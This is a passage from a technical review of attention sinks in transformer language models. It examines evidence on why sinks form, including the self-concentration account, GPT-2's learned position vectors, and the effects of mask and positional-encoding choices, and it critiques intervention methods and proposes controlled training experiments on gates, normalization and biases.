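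The early layers might detect this state by the size of the attention output. If value vectors point in unrelated directions, an even average of 16 of them is a quarter as long as a single one. A feed-forward layer could create a massive activation when the output is unusually long. Kiya and colleagues did not trace this step or identify the heads involved.

A text that consists of one repeated token separates the two ideas, because all its tokens have the same value vector. A token can then attend to many others and still receive an unmixed output. Gu and colleagues prove by induction what happens in a model that adds no position vector:

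1. All tokens enter the first layer with the same vector, so they have the same value vector.
2. The attention weights may depend on distance, but any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. All tokens therefore receive the same output.
3. The feed-forward block processes each token separately, so all tokens also leave the layer with the same vector.
4. The same argument applies to every later layer.

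Every token in such a text therefore has the same hidden state as the first one, including the massive activations. This explains why the Llama and Mistral models lose their sinks on this input. The loss is further evidence against a special role for the unrotated key, since the first token's key is still unrotated and no sink forms.

Kiya and colleagues then inserted one different token into the repeated text. Tokens before the insertion remain unmixed, and tokens after it can receive a mixture. The table gives the sink rate on the first token in texts of 64 tokens.

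| Model | No different token | Different token in position 1 | In position 2 | In position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.00% | 77.54% | 79.55% | 68.29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00% | 77.40% | 80.42% | 68.76% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 54.82% | 54.04% | 41.79% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00% | 15.48% | 15.68% | 7.37% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.00% | 0.55% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The texts with the different token in position 2 are the most informative. Their first token is identical to the 62 tokens from position 3 onward, yet it becomes the sink, as the hypothesis predicts. If heads simply attended to whichever token stood out, the second token would be the sink. When the different token is in position 3, the first two tokens are identical, neither has mixed in information from a different token, and they share the attention. In Llama 2, the sink rate on the first token of these texts drops from 68.29% to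 8.43% when the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

A token late in these texts can still attend to almost nothing but copies of itself. If attention were even, the one different token would supply less than 2% of the mixture at position 64. Either a slight mixture is enough to prevent a massive activation, or early heads give the different token much more than an even share. The definition of value-non-mixing treats mixing as all or nothing, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Kiya and colleagues leave a graded measure to future work.

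Pythia-1B is the clearest exception. Forcing self-concentration worked well in this model, but repeated tokens produced almost no sinks in texts of 64 tokens. In texts of 16 tokens, putting a different token at the start raised the sink rate from 0.67% to 62.19%. The threshold is easier to pass in a short text, but this applies to both conditions, so the effect seems to exist in Pythia-1B and to weaken as attention is split among more copies.

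The hypothesis is therefore well supported in three of the five models. All five use RoPE, and none of the experiments test whether the same mechanism produces sinks that occur naturally in the middle of a text.

### Learned position vectors in GPT-2

In GPT-2, the positional encoding creates the sink. The model adds a learned vector $p_i$ to the token in position *i*, so the first token can be distinguished from the others before any attention takes place. This is why GPT2-XL keeps a sink in 62% of its heads when the text is one repeated token.

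*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* traces how the 124-million-parameter version turns this mark into a sink. Queries and keys in GPT-2 include learned constants, $b_Q$ and $b_K$. With $x_i$ for a token's vector as a row, the product of a query and a key has four terms:

$$(x_iW_Q+b_Q)(x_jW_K+b_K)^{\top}=x_iW_Q(x_jW_K)^{\top}+x_iW_Qb_K^{\top}+b_Q(x_jW_K)^{\top}+b_Qb_K^{\top}$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every key, so softmax cancels them. The third term depends on the key but not on the current token's vector. If it is large for one token, every query gives that token a high logit. The first token acquires such a term in three steps:

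1. The first feed-forward layer turns $p_1$ into a vector with three enormous coordinates, numbers 138, 378 and 447.
2. The key matrix $W_K$ maps these coordinates to a direction close to that of $b_Q$.
3. The third term is therefore large for the first token in most heads of the deeper layers. For tokens in other positions, the processed position vector tends to point away from $b_Q$.

The researchers tested each step on 300 texts of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the average attention from the second half of each text to the first position in layers 4 to 11.

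| Change to the model | Attention to position 1 | Share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100.0% |
| Position vector 1 replaced by position vector 2 | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 swapped | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Raw position vectors of positions 1 and 2 swapped | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| All position vectors removed | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| First token's own embedding set to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
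| Query constants $b_Q$ set to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| All feed-forward blocks skipped | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Key matrix ignores the three large coordinates | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Key matrix ignores three random coordinates | 0.563 | 100.0% |

Both swaps take place in the output of the first feed-forward layer. One exchanges the directions of the processed signals, each of which is a position vector plus the layer's output for that vector. The other exchanges the directions of the raw position vectors. Only the first swap removes the sink, so later layers respond to the processed signal. The effect of replacing the raw vector at the input shows that it still matters as the source of that signal.

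That replacement also provides a direct contrast with RoPE models. When the first token is given the second position vector, it is still self-concentrated but receives only 1.7% of the attention, compared with about 3.4% under an even spread. Self-concentration alone therefore does not produce a sink in GPT-2, and which word comes first hardly matters.

Since models that lack one of the circuit's components still form sinks, the paper concludes that no single circuit produces them in all architectures. The architectures could still share a looser pattern, in which something marks the first token, early layers strengthen the mark, and later heads give that token a high logit. The mark is a learned vector in GPT-2 and, if Kiya and colleagues are right, an unmixed output in RoPE models.

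The experiments cover one small model. They also leave part of the sink unexplained, because nearly half the attention remains when the query constants are zero.

### Sliding windows and prefixes

Researchers can also test the causal mask's role by changing it during training. For this test, Wu and colleagues treat the mask as a network with an arrow from each token to every token that may attend to it. They call a token a centre node if one can reach every other token from it by following arrows. Under a causal mask, the first token is the only centre node.

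They measure the influence of token *j* on token *i* by multiplying the attention matrices of all layers:

$$P^{(t)}_{ij}=\big(A^{(t)}A^{(t-1)}\cdots A^{(0)}\big)_{ij}$$

As layers are added, all influence shifts to the centre nodes. Under a causal mask, this is the drift towards the first token described earlier. Wu and colleagues prove similar results for two other masks:

- **Sliding window.** Each token can attend only to the most recent tokens. The first token's share of influence still approaches 1, but more slowly when the window is narrow.
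- **Prefix mask.** The first *K* tokens can all attend to one another, and every later token can attend to them. Their combined share approaches 1, and each keeps some of it.

Wu and colleagues connect these results to the sinks that Gu and colleagues found in models trained with the same masks. With a sliding window, the sink formed on the first token of the text rather than on the earliest token in each window. With a five-token prefix, Gu and colleagues report that the sink formed on only one of the prefix tokens, although Wu and colleagues describe this result as sinks on all of them.

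However, a token can have a large influence across layers without receiving much attention within any one layer. If each of three tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, only a third of the last token's attention goes to the first in each layer, so there is no sink. Yet after ten layers, the first token accounts for 99.8% of the influence on the last. With a sliding window, distant tokens cannot attend to the first token, but its influence on them still approaches 1 as layers are added. The theorems therefore explain why deep attention-only models favour early tokens, but not why heads place so much weight on one of them.

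Wu and colleagues trained two-layer attention networks on a retrieval task in which the relevant item was always either first or last. With a causal mask and no positional encoding, the networks learned to favour the first item but not the last. With RoPE or sinusoidal encodings, they learned to favour both. The mask can therefore provide information about where a text begins without acting as a general positional encoding.

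The self-concentration account correctly predicts that the earliest token in a window will not become a sink. That token could attend to older tokens when the model processed it, so its output was already mixed. In a prefix, every token can attend to the others, so none is forced to attend only to itself. A sink still forms, so self-concentration is not necessary when a model is trained with a different mask.

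Training data can also move the sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training text with a random one, that token had a sink rate of 27.03%. When they replaced the first two tokens, the sink moved to the second, which had a rate of 14.08% compared with 1.98% for the first. Unlike the first token, the second can attend to a token other than itself and is rotated by the positional encoding. Replacing only the second token left the sink on the first. In both settings where the first token was random, the sink formed on a token with no information about the text, which fits accounts in which the sink should contribute as little as possible. It is unclear why the sink formed on the second random token rather than the first when both were replaced.

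### Distances beyond the training length

Although RoPE does not select the first token, it could determine how far the sink reaches. The distance to the first token grows throughout a text, and so does the relative rotation. For a single pair of coordinates that turns by ω per token, and a sink key that points in the same direction as the query before rotation, the sink logit at distance *d* is

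$$z(d)=z_0\cos(\omega d)$$

According to Wu and colleagues, the slowest coordinates typically turn by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. Suppose that $z_0$ is 12 and that all content keys have a logit of 0. At 4,096 tokens, the sink logit is 11.0 and the sink weight is 0.94. At 12,000 tokens, the logit is 4.3 and the weight is less than 0.01. Training on texts of 4,096 tokens does not cover the longer distances, so it could not have corrected this decline.

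Real heads combine many pairs of coordinates, so the calculation shows only that a sink can fail in this way. The ungated model's scores dropped after Qiu and colleagues extended its context length, which is consistent with this failure, but those scores measure accuracy, not sink weight. A better test would measure both in the same model, at context lengths below and above its training length.

### Sinks at later positions

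Neither the encoding of the first position nor the causal mask directly explains sinks on later tokens, such as the first full stop in Llama 2, because these tokens can attend to everything before them. Kiya and colleagues leave open whether value-non-mixing applies to these later tokens.

Without BOS, Mistral may still form strong sinks, but on a different word in each passage instead of on the first token. Only 3.43% of its heads have a sink on the first token, and the rates at some later positions are unusually high: 6.60% at position 8, 1.87% at position 15 and 3.73% at position 16. If 93% of heads had their sink at the same position in one passage out of 100, that passage would add 0.93 percentage points to the rate there. The rates at positions 15 and 16 are almost exactly what two and four such passages would produce.

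The relocated BOS token shows that a distinctive embedding can be enough to create a sink in the middle of a text. The embedding cannot fully explain sinks at full stops, because every full stop has the same embedding and the later ones in Llama 2 do not become sinks. Some early heads may attend to earlier copies of the current token. The first full stop has no earlier copy, so it would attend mostly to itself and its output from those heads would contain little from other tokens, while later full stops would attend to the first. Forcing the second full stop to attend only to itself in the first three layers would test this. If it then became a sink, the same mechanism could explain sinks at the first position and at later ones.

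## Experiments that can separate the explanations

An attention map cannot show why a sink exists, because a head that outputs nothing, a head that adds a constant and a head that avoids mixing tokens can all give most of their attention to one token. Researchers tell these cases apart by either changing the sink in a trained model and measuring the effect, or changing the architecture and training a new model.

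### Side effects of interventions

Every intervention on a trained model changes something besides the sink. With *s* for the sink weight and $\bar v$ for the content average, a head normally outputs $s\,v_{\text{sink}}+(1-s)\,\bar v$. The common interventions alter this output as follows:

| Intervention | Head's output afterwards | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value vector to zero | $(1-s)\,\bar v$ | Removes any constant that later layers rely on |
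| Replace the value vector with its average over many texts | $s\,v_{\text{average}}+(1-s)\,\bar v$ | None if the value is the same in every text |
| Mask the sink and renormalize | $\bar v$ | Multiplies the content's contribution by 1/(1 − *s*) |
| Remove the head | 0 | Removes the head's work on other tokens too |
| Delete the token from the text | Hard to predict | Changes every head in every layer |

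Masking the sink is the easiest experiment to misinterpret. If the sink's weight *s* is 0.8, renormalizing multiplies the contribution of every other token by five, and if *s* is 0.95, it multiplies it by twenty. A head that was adding almost nothing to the residual stream then adds a full-sized average. The no-op, gate and over-mixing accounts all predict that this does harm, so finding harm doesn't favour any of them. Lowering the sink's logit has much the same effect. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) typically subtracts 10, which would reduce a weight of 0.8 to about 0.0002. Masking without renormalizing gives the same output as setting the sink's value to zero.

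Setting the sink token's value vector to zero leaves the other tokens' contributions unchanged, so it tests whether the sink's own value matters. Replacing that vector with its average across texts tests whether it carries information about the particular text. This replacement changes nothing for a BOS token in first position, because its value vector is the same in every text.

Deleting the token is the least specific test because it gives the model an unfamiliar input, as in the Gemma experiment. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that a BOS token can be important to a model even if many of the heads that attend to it are expendable. Deleting the token is therefore weak evidence about whether the model needs those heads.

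Comparing two interventions can be more informative than running either alone. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, took the attention that heads in Mistral-7B give to sinks and spread it evenly over the 64 most recent tokens. In layers 0 and 8, this did more damage than removing the head, even though removal also eliminates any useful work the head does. Adding an unwanted average of token values can therefore be worse than adding nothing. Oskin counts the first 64 positions and some other tokens as sinks, so the test also moved attention away from tokens other than BOS. The result supports the idea that sinks protect the residual stream, but it fits both the no-op account and the over-mixing account.

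Removing a head is also easy to get wrong. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) compared a correct and an incorrect method in GPT-2 small. The incorrect method sets part of the attention layer's output to zero after the model has combined the heads, so it removes a mixture of several heads. Its results had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of the correct method, and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. Huang also recommends comparing the chosen heads with random heads from the same layers, and measuring the probability of the right answer because accuracy near 0% or 100% can hide a change.

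Masking a sink is hard to control for, because no ordinary token receives nearly as much attention. Masking a random token therefore scales up the remaining tokens' weights far less. A fairer control would keep the sink's contribution but multiply the other tokens' contribution by 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the sink's attention weight. The output would be $s\,v_{\text{sink}}+\bar v$, where $\bar v$ is the attention-weighted average of the other tokens' values. Comparing this control with masking would isolate the effect of the sink's value.

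### Null sinks and broadcast sinks

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes null sinks, which let a head do nothing, from broadcast sinks, which send the same vector to many tokens.

A null sink must have a short value vector. If the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, the head's output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than *V*, then

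$$\|v_{\text{sink}}\|\;\le\;\frac{\delta+\varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.02 and *V* = 1, the sink's value vector can have a length of at most 0.074. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, and the head's outputs at different tokens are nearly multiples of that vector. The stable rank of the output matrix measures how close the outputs are to lying along one direction. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and it equals 1 if all outputs lie along one direction.

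Fesser and colleagues tested the distinction on two artificial tasks with 32 tokens. In the null task, a single head must add nothing to some tokens and cancel the vectors of others. In the broadcast task, a two-layer model must find one selected token and add a rotated copy of it to every token. The table gives the mean squared error after each intervention.

| Intervention | Null sink | Broadcast sink, layer 1 | Broadcast sink, layer 2 |
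|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Value set to zero | 0.019 | 4.365 | 3.073 |
| Value taken from the sink in another input | 0.019 | 0.102 | 1.949 |
| Value taken from an ordinary token in another input | 0.500 | 0.255 | 2.013 |
| Sink masked, other weights renormalized | 0.144 | 0.589 | 2.269 |

The null sink's value does not matter as long as it stays small. Masking the sink still raises the error more than sevenfold, because the head then has to mix ordinary values. A researcher who only masked the sink could have wrongly concluded that it carries information.

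In the broadcast model, zeroing the sink's value does severe damage in both layers, so it doesn't show which layer carries information specific to the input. Replacing the value with one from another input's sink does show this. In layer 1, the swap does little harm, so the value there must supply something that is nearly the same for every input. In layer 2, the swap makes the model broadcast the other input's token, and the error measured against the correct output for that token falls from 1.914 to 0.230.

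The same diagnostics separate two groups of sinks in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer. Sinks in the early and middle layers have value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, and zeroing them has little effect. Sinks in deeper layers have value vectors of ordinary length and outputs with a stable rank near 1, and zeroing them changes the final representations substantially. Replacing one of these value vectors with the head's average sink value, or with the value from another image, changes the representations much less. Most of what these sinks broadcast is the same for every image, so they are closer to implicit bias terms than to messages about the image.

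Output gates had opposite effects on null sinks and broadcast sinks. In a vision transformer that Fesser and colleagues trained for 50 epochs, adding a gate reduced null sinks from 0.25 per image to none and raised broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. ImageNet accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.0%. Gated language models might also have broadcast sinks, but Qiu and colleagues measured attention to the first token, which would miss any that formed at other tokens.

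The null diagnosis applies well to language models, where sinks usually have short value vectors, but the broadcast diagnosis applies only partly. Vision transformers have no causal mask, so a sink can collect information from the whole image and pass it on. In a causal model, the first token can broadcast only a constant or information about itself, while a sink further into the text can also pass on information from earlier tokens.

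*BOS Summary* (2026) lets the BOS token attend to the rest of the prompt while the model processes it, and leaves the mask for all other tokens unchanged. The paper reports that this helps several trained models reason about text and images. Later tokens can therefore use information from BOS if it has any, but the result does not show that BOS supplies information to them under the normal mask. The paper also notes that relaxing the mask alone gave an earlier method, OutRo, little improvement on video and audio-visual questions.

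### Removing sinks from diffusion models

Diffusion transformers generate an image by removing noise from all parts of it over many steps. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, masked sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 on 553 prompts. They defined the sink as the key that received the most attention in each head at each step. Masking it in layer 12 changed CLIP-T, an automatic score for how well an image matches its prompt, by −0.0005. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.0017 to 0.0007, within the margin of 0.002 they treat as negligible. Changing the sinks' value vectors had no clear effect on this score either.

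The images did change. In a stricter test on 64 prompts, masking the top key in all heads of the layer produced a visual difference of 0.347 on a standard scale, compared with 0.053 for masking a random key. Masking more keys also began to affect quality. Scores from HPS-v2, a model that predicts human preferences, were 0.005 lower than with random masking when Wu and Summa masked 10 keys, and 0.020 lower when they masked 50.

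We can infer little about language models from these results, mainly because the sinks were much weaker. The top key in layer 12 received 9.5% of the attention on average, so masking it multiplies the other contributions by only about 1.1. The sinks also changed position between steps, and later steps could correct an error in an earlier one. Wu and Summa limit their conclusion to the scores they used and do not test whether sinks help during training.

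Diffusion language models seem to tolerate the loss of sinks too. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that masking their strongest sinks causes only minor drops in performance, whereas removing sinks can severely harm autoregressive models. The difference therefore does not come from working with images alone. It could come from the causal mask, the fixed position of the sink, or the chance to revise earlier output, but these experiments change all three at once.

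### Weakening a sink without removing it

A trained language model may depend on its sink and still work slightly better with a weaker one. Shi, Wang and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-4B in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026). In the layers after the first token develops its massive activation, they masked some coordinates of that token's input to attention by setting them to zero, starting with those with the largest normalization weights. The table gives average scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning, with one series for masking applied only after fine-tuning and another for fine-tuning with the mask in place.

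| Share of coordinates masked | Mask applied after fine-tuning | Mask present during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43 | 64.43 |
| 10% | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 30% | 64.88 | 64.73 |
| 50% | 64.74 | 64.76 |
| 70% | 64.63 | 64.88 |
| 100% | 37.89 | 62.24 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that sinks are useful but too rigid. Partial masking improves results by at most half a point, so the collapse at 100% masking is the more important result. Fine-tuning with the mask reduces that drop from 26.5 points to 2.2. Most of the damage therefore comes from removing a sink that the model has learned to use, and much less from a lasting need for that token.

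The full mask also leaves the first token in the attention computation. If the model has no biases in its key and value projections, an input of zero gives the token a key and a value of zero. Its logit is then 0 for every query, so it acts exactly like the 1 that Evan Miller adds to the denominator of softmax. The experiment therefore replaces a strong sink with a weak one whose value vector is zero.

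The damage also depends on the task. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, was almost the same with a full mask (20.89) as without one (20.26). On the harder Math500, the mask lowered the score from 43.00 to 38.33. Shi and colleagues' statement that full removal "consistently degrades performance" is therefore too strong.

This study uses a causal language model of realistic size, so it applies more directly to language models than the work on images does. But the mask changes the key and the value together, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect comes from losing a place for spare attention or from losing a constant in the output. Repeating the experiment while masking only the key or only the value would separate these possibilities.

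### What each explanation predicts

Training a model from scratch avoids the problem of learned dependence. The next table lists what each explanation predicts about sinks in such a model. A dash means the explanation makes no clear prediction.

| Change | Normalization | Value bias | Gate | Over-mixing | Position or mask | Already run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | Disappear | Stay | Disappear | Disappear | – | Yes |
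| Output gate, softmax kept | Stay | Stay | Disappear | Disappear | – | Yes |
| Learned value added to the output | Stay | Disappear | Stay | Stay | – | Small models |
| Learned key with zero value | Move to the key | Stay | Move to the key | Move to the key | – | Yes |
| No positional encoding | – | – | – | – | Encoding: leave the first token. Mask: stay there | Small models |
| Altered mask | – | – | – | Fewer if tokens mix less | Encoding: stay on the first token. Mask: may move | Small models |
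| More attention layers, nothing else changed | – | – | – | More | – | No |
| Longer training texts | – | – | – | More | – | Yes, with conflicting results |

The normalization column describes the claim that the sum-to-one constraint is enough to produce sinks. A weaker version is that the constraint produces sinks only if a head has no other way to reduce its output. This version makes the same predictions as the gate account. The gate and over-mixing accounts predict the same results for the first four changes, since anything that silences a head also stops it from mixing tokens. Adding a gate to another model therefore cannot separate them. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) notes that a gate also weakens the training signal that passes through the sink's value vector, so a sink might disappear partly for that reason.

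*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that two ways of compensating for differences in scale between positions eliminated sinks in a small Llama-style model, with perplexity comparable to or better than the baseline's. If a model with ordinary softmax and no gate can do without sinks, that is evidence against every account in which sinks meet a need. However, a larger model might still need them, or sinks might have formed at positions that the measurement missed.

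Graph transformers, which process networks of connected points, can test the over-mixing account because they also face over-smoothing. *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?* (2026) found that the graph transformer GRIT rarely forms sinks on molecules and forms fewer when trained on larger graphs. Replacing GRIT's gated logit with an ordinary product of query and key made sinks far more common. Pressure to limit mixing is therefore not enough to produce sinks, and the form of the attention score also matters.

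Training can raise or lower the sink rate. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), models with a method called "Force-sink Masking" had sink rates of about 90%, and models with gated attention had rates of about 0.8%. Such methods would let researchers vary the sink rate and measure the effects.

### Gated and ungated models at several depths

An experiment on over-mixing has to vary depth, measure mixing directly, and include a switch that stops mixing without silencing the head. No study described here does all three. The missing switch is easy to build. Where an output gate only scales a head's output by a gate value $g_i$, a "self-gate" would blend that output with the token's own value vector:

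$$o_i'=g_i\,o_i+(1-g_i)\,v_i$$

A closed self-gate has the same effect as diagonal attention. If sinks serve to limit mixing, a self-gate should remove them as effectively as an output gate does. If their purpose is instead to let heads output nothing, they should remain when a self-gate is added.

Researchers could train Llama-style models with 6, 12, 24 and 48 layers, each 1,024 dimensions wide with eight heads of 128 dimensions. At each depth, they would compare four versions:

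- no gate
- an output gate with one value per head, computed from the current hidden state
- a self-gate computed in the same way
- no gate, but with the positional compensation from *Transformers Are Born Biased*, to obtain a model with neither gates nor sinks

With three random seeds, this makes 48 runs, and the largest model has about 600 million parameters. All would train on the same 10 billion tokens, in texts of 2,048 tokens that start with BOS. The learning rate needs separate tuning at each depth because it affects the sink rate. Deeper models also predict better, so researchers should compare the models at the end of training and when each reaches the final loss of the six-layer model without a gate.

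The first measurement is how far the *n* content tokens of a text differ in direction at each layer:

$$D=1-\left\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i}{\|x_i\|}\right\|^2$$

*D* is 0 if all the vectors point the same way and close to 1 if many vectors point in unrelated directions. The sum leaves out BOS and any other token with massive activations.

The second measurement is sensitivity. Researchers would add a random vector to the embedding of one content token *i*, 1% as long as the embedding, and record the relative change at a later token *j* in the last layer:

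$$S_{ij}=\frac{\|\Delta x_j\|/\|x_j\|}{\|\Delta x_i\|/\|x_i\|}$$

Researchers should repeat this test with whole-word substitutions, which can switch a head on where a tiny change cannot. The changes must not affect the sink. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, added noise to the shortest quarter of each head's value vectors. In models with 124 million parameters, this raised the loss by 0.110 in the standard model and by 0.021 in one with a learned sink logit. But the standard model's sink has a short value vector and was probably among the targets, so part of that model's increase in loss may come from corrupting the sink.

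Three results would count against the over-mixing account:

- Sinks disappear with the output gate but survive the self-gate.
- At equal loss, the ungated models form no more sinks as depth increases.
- At 48 layers, the version without gates or sinks predicts as well as the gated one, and its tokens remain as distinct.

If sinks disappear equally with both gates, that would count against the no-op account, because the self-gate does not let a head output nothing. An increase in sinks with depth would be weaker evidence for over-mixing, since the no-op account can also explain it.

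### Crossing normalization, gate and bias

The other missing experiment would vary normalization, gates and biases together, because separate studies cannot show whether one of them makes another unnecessary. Wang comes closest, with models of 10 to 350 million parameters trained with a learned sink logit, a gate on the value vectors, both or neither. At 124 million parameters, the logit lowered the loss by 0.0052, the better of two gates by 0.0091, and the combination by 0.0106. The separate gains add up to 0.0143, so about a quarter of that total overlaps.

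Like the value gates Qiu and colleagues tested, Wang's gates do not depend on the current token. The better gate left 7.1% of attention on the first token, compared with 6.0% in the standard model and 0.5% with the sink logit. The gate in the new design should therefore act on the head's output and depend on the current token. Wang also kept softmax normalization in every model.

A full design would combine these options:

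- **Normalization:** softmax, or sigmoid weights without division by their sum.
- **Gate:** none, or an output gate with one value per head.
- **Bias:** none, a learned value added to the head's output, a learned key with a value of zero, or both.

In the sigmoid models, each weight is computed independently and the learned key's value is zero, so the key has no effect. That leaves eight softmax models and four sigmoid models to train. Each should have 24 layers, about 300 million parameters and its own tuned learning rate. Three seeds are too few to detect small gains. At 350 million parameters, the same sink logit gave improvements of 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026 across Wang's three seeds. Using five seeds per model would require 60 runs.

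Researchers should compare sinks at equal validation loss, using the highest final loss among the 12 models as the common level. They should compare the gains from each component at equal training length, since matching the loss would remove the differences they want to measure. They also need to look for sinks at every position and test them by zeroing and swapping their values. In sigmoid models, they should also report the total attention weight, because rescaling can create apparent sinks.

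| Result | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid models without a gate or bias form strong sinks | Both the normalization account and the gate account |
| Softmax models with a gate lose their sinks | The claim that the sum-to-one constraint is enough to produce sinks |
| Softmax models with a gate keep null sinks | The gate account |
| The learned value alone leaves sinks unchanged | The value-bias account |
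| With a learned key, sinks on the first token disappear only after the learned value is added | The claim that sinks only store spare attention |
| In softmax models, the gains from the gate and the learned key add up in full | The claim that both replace the same function |
| The gate lowers the loss as much in sigmoid models as in softmax models | The claim that gates help mainly by replacing sinks |
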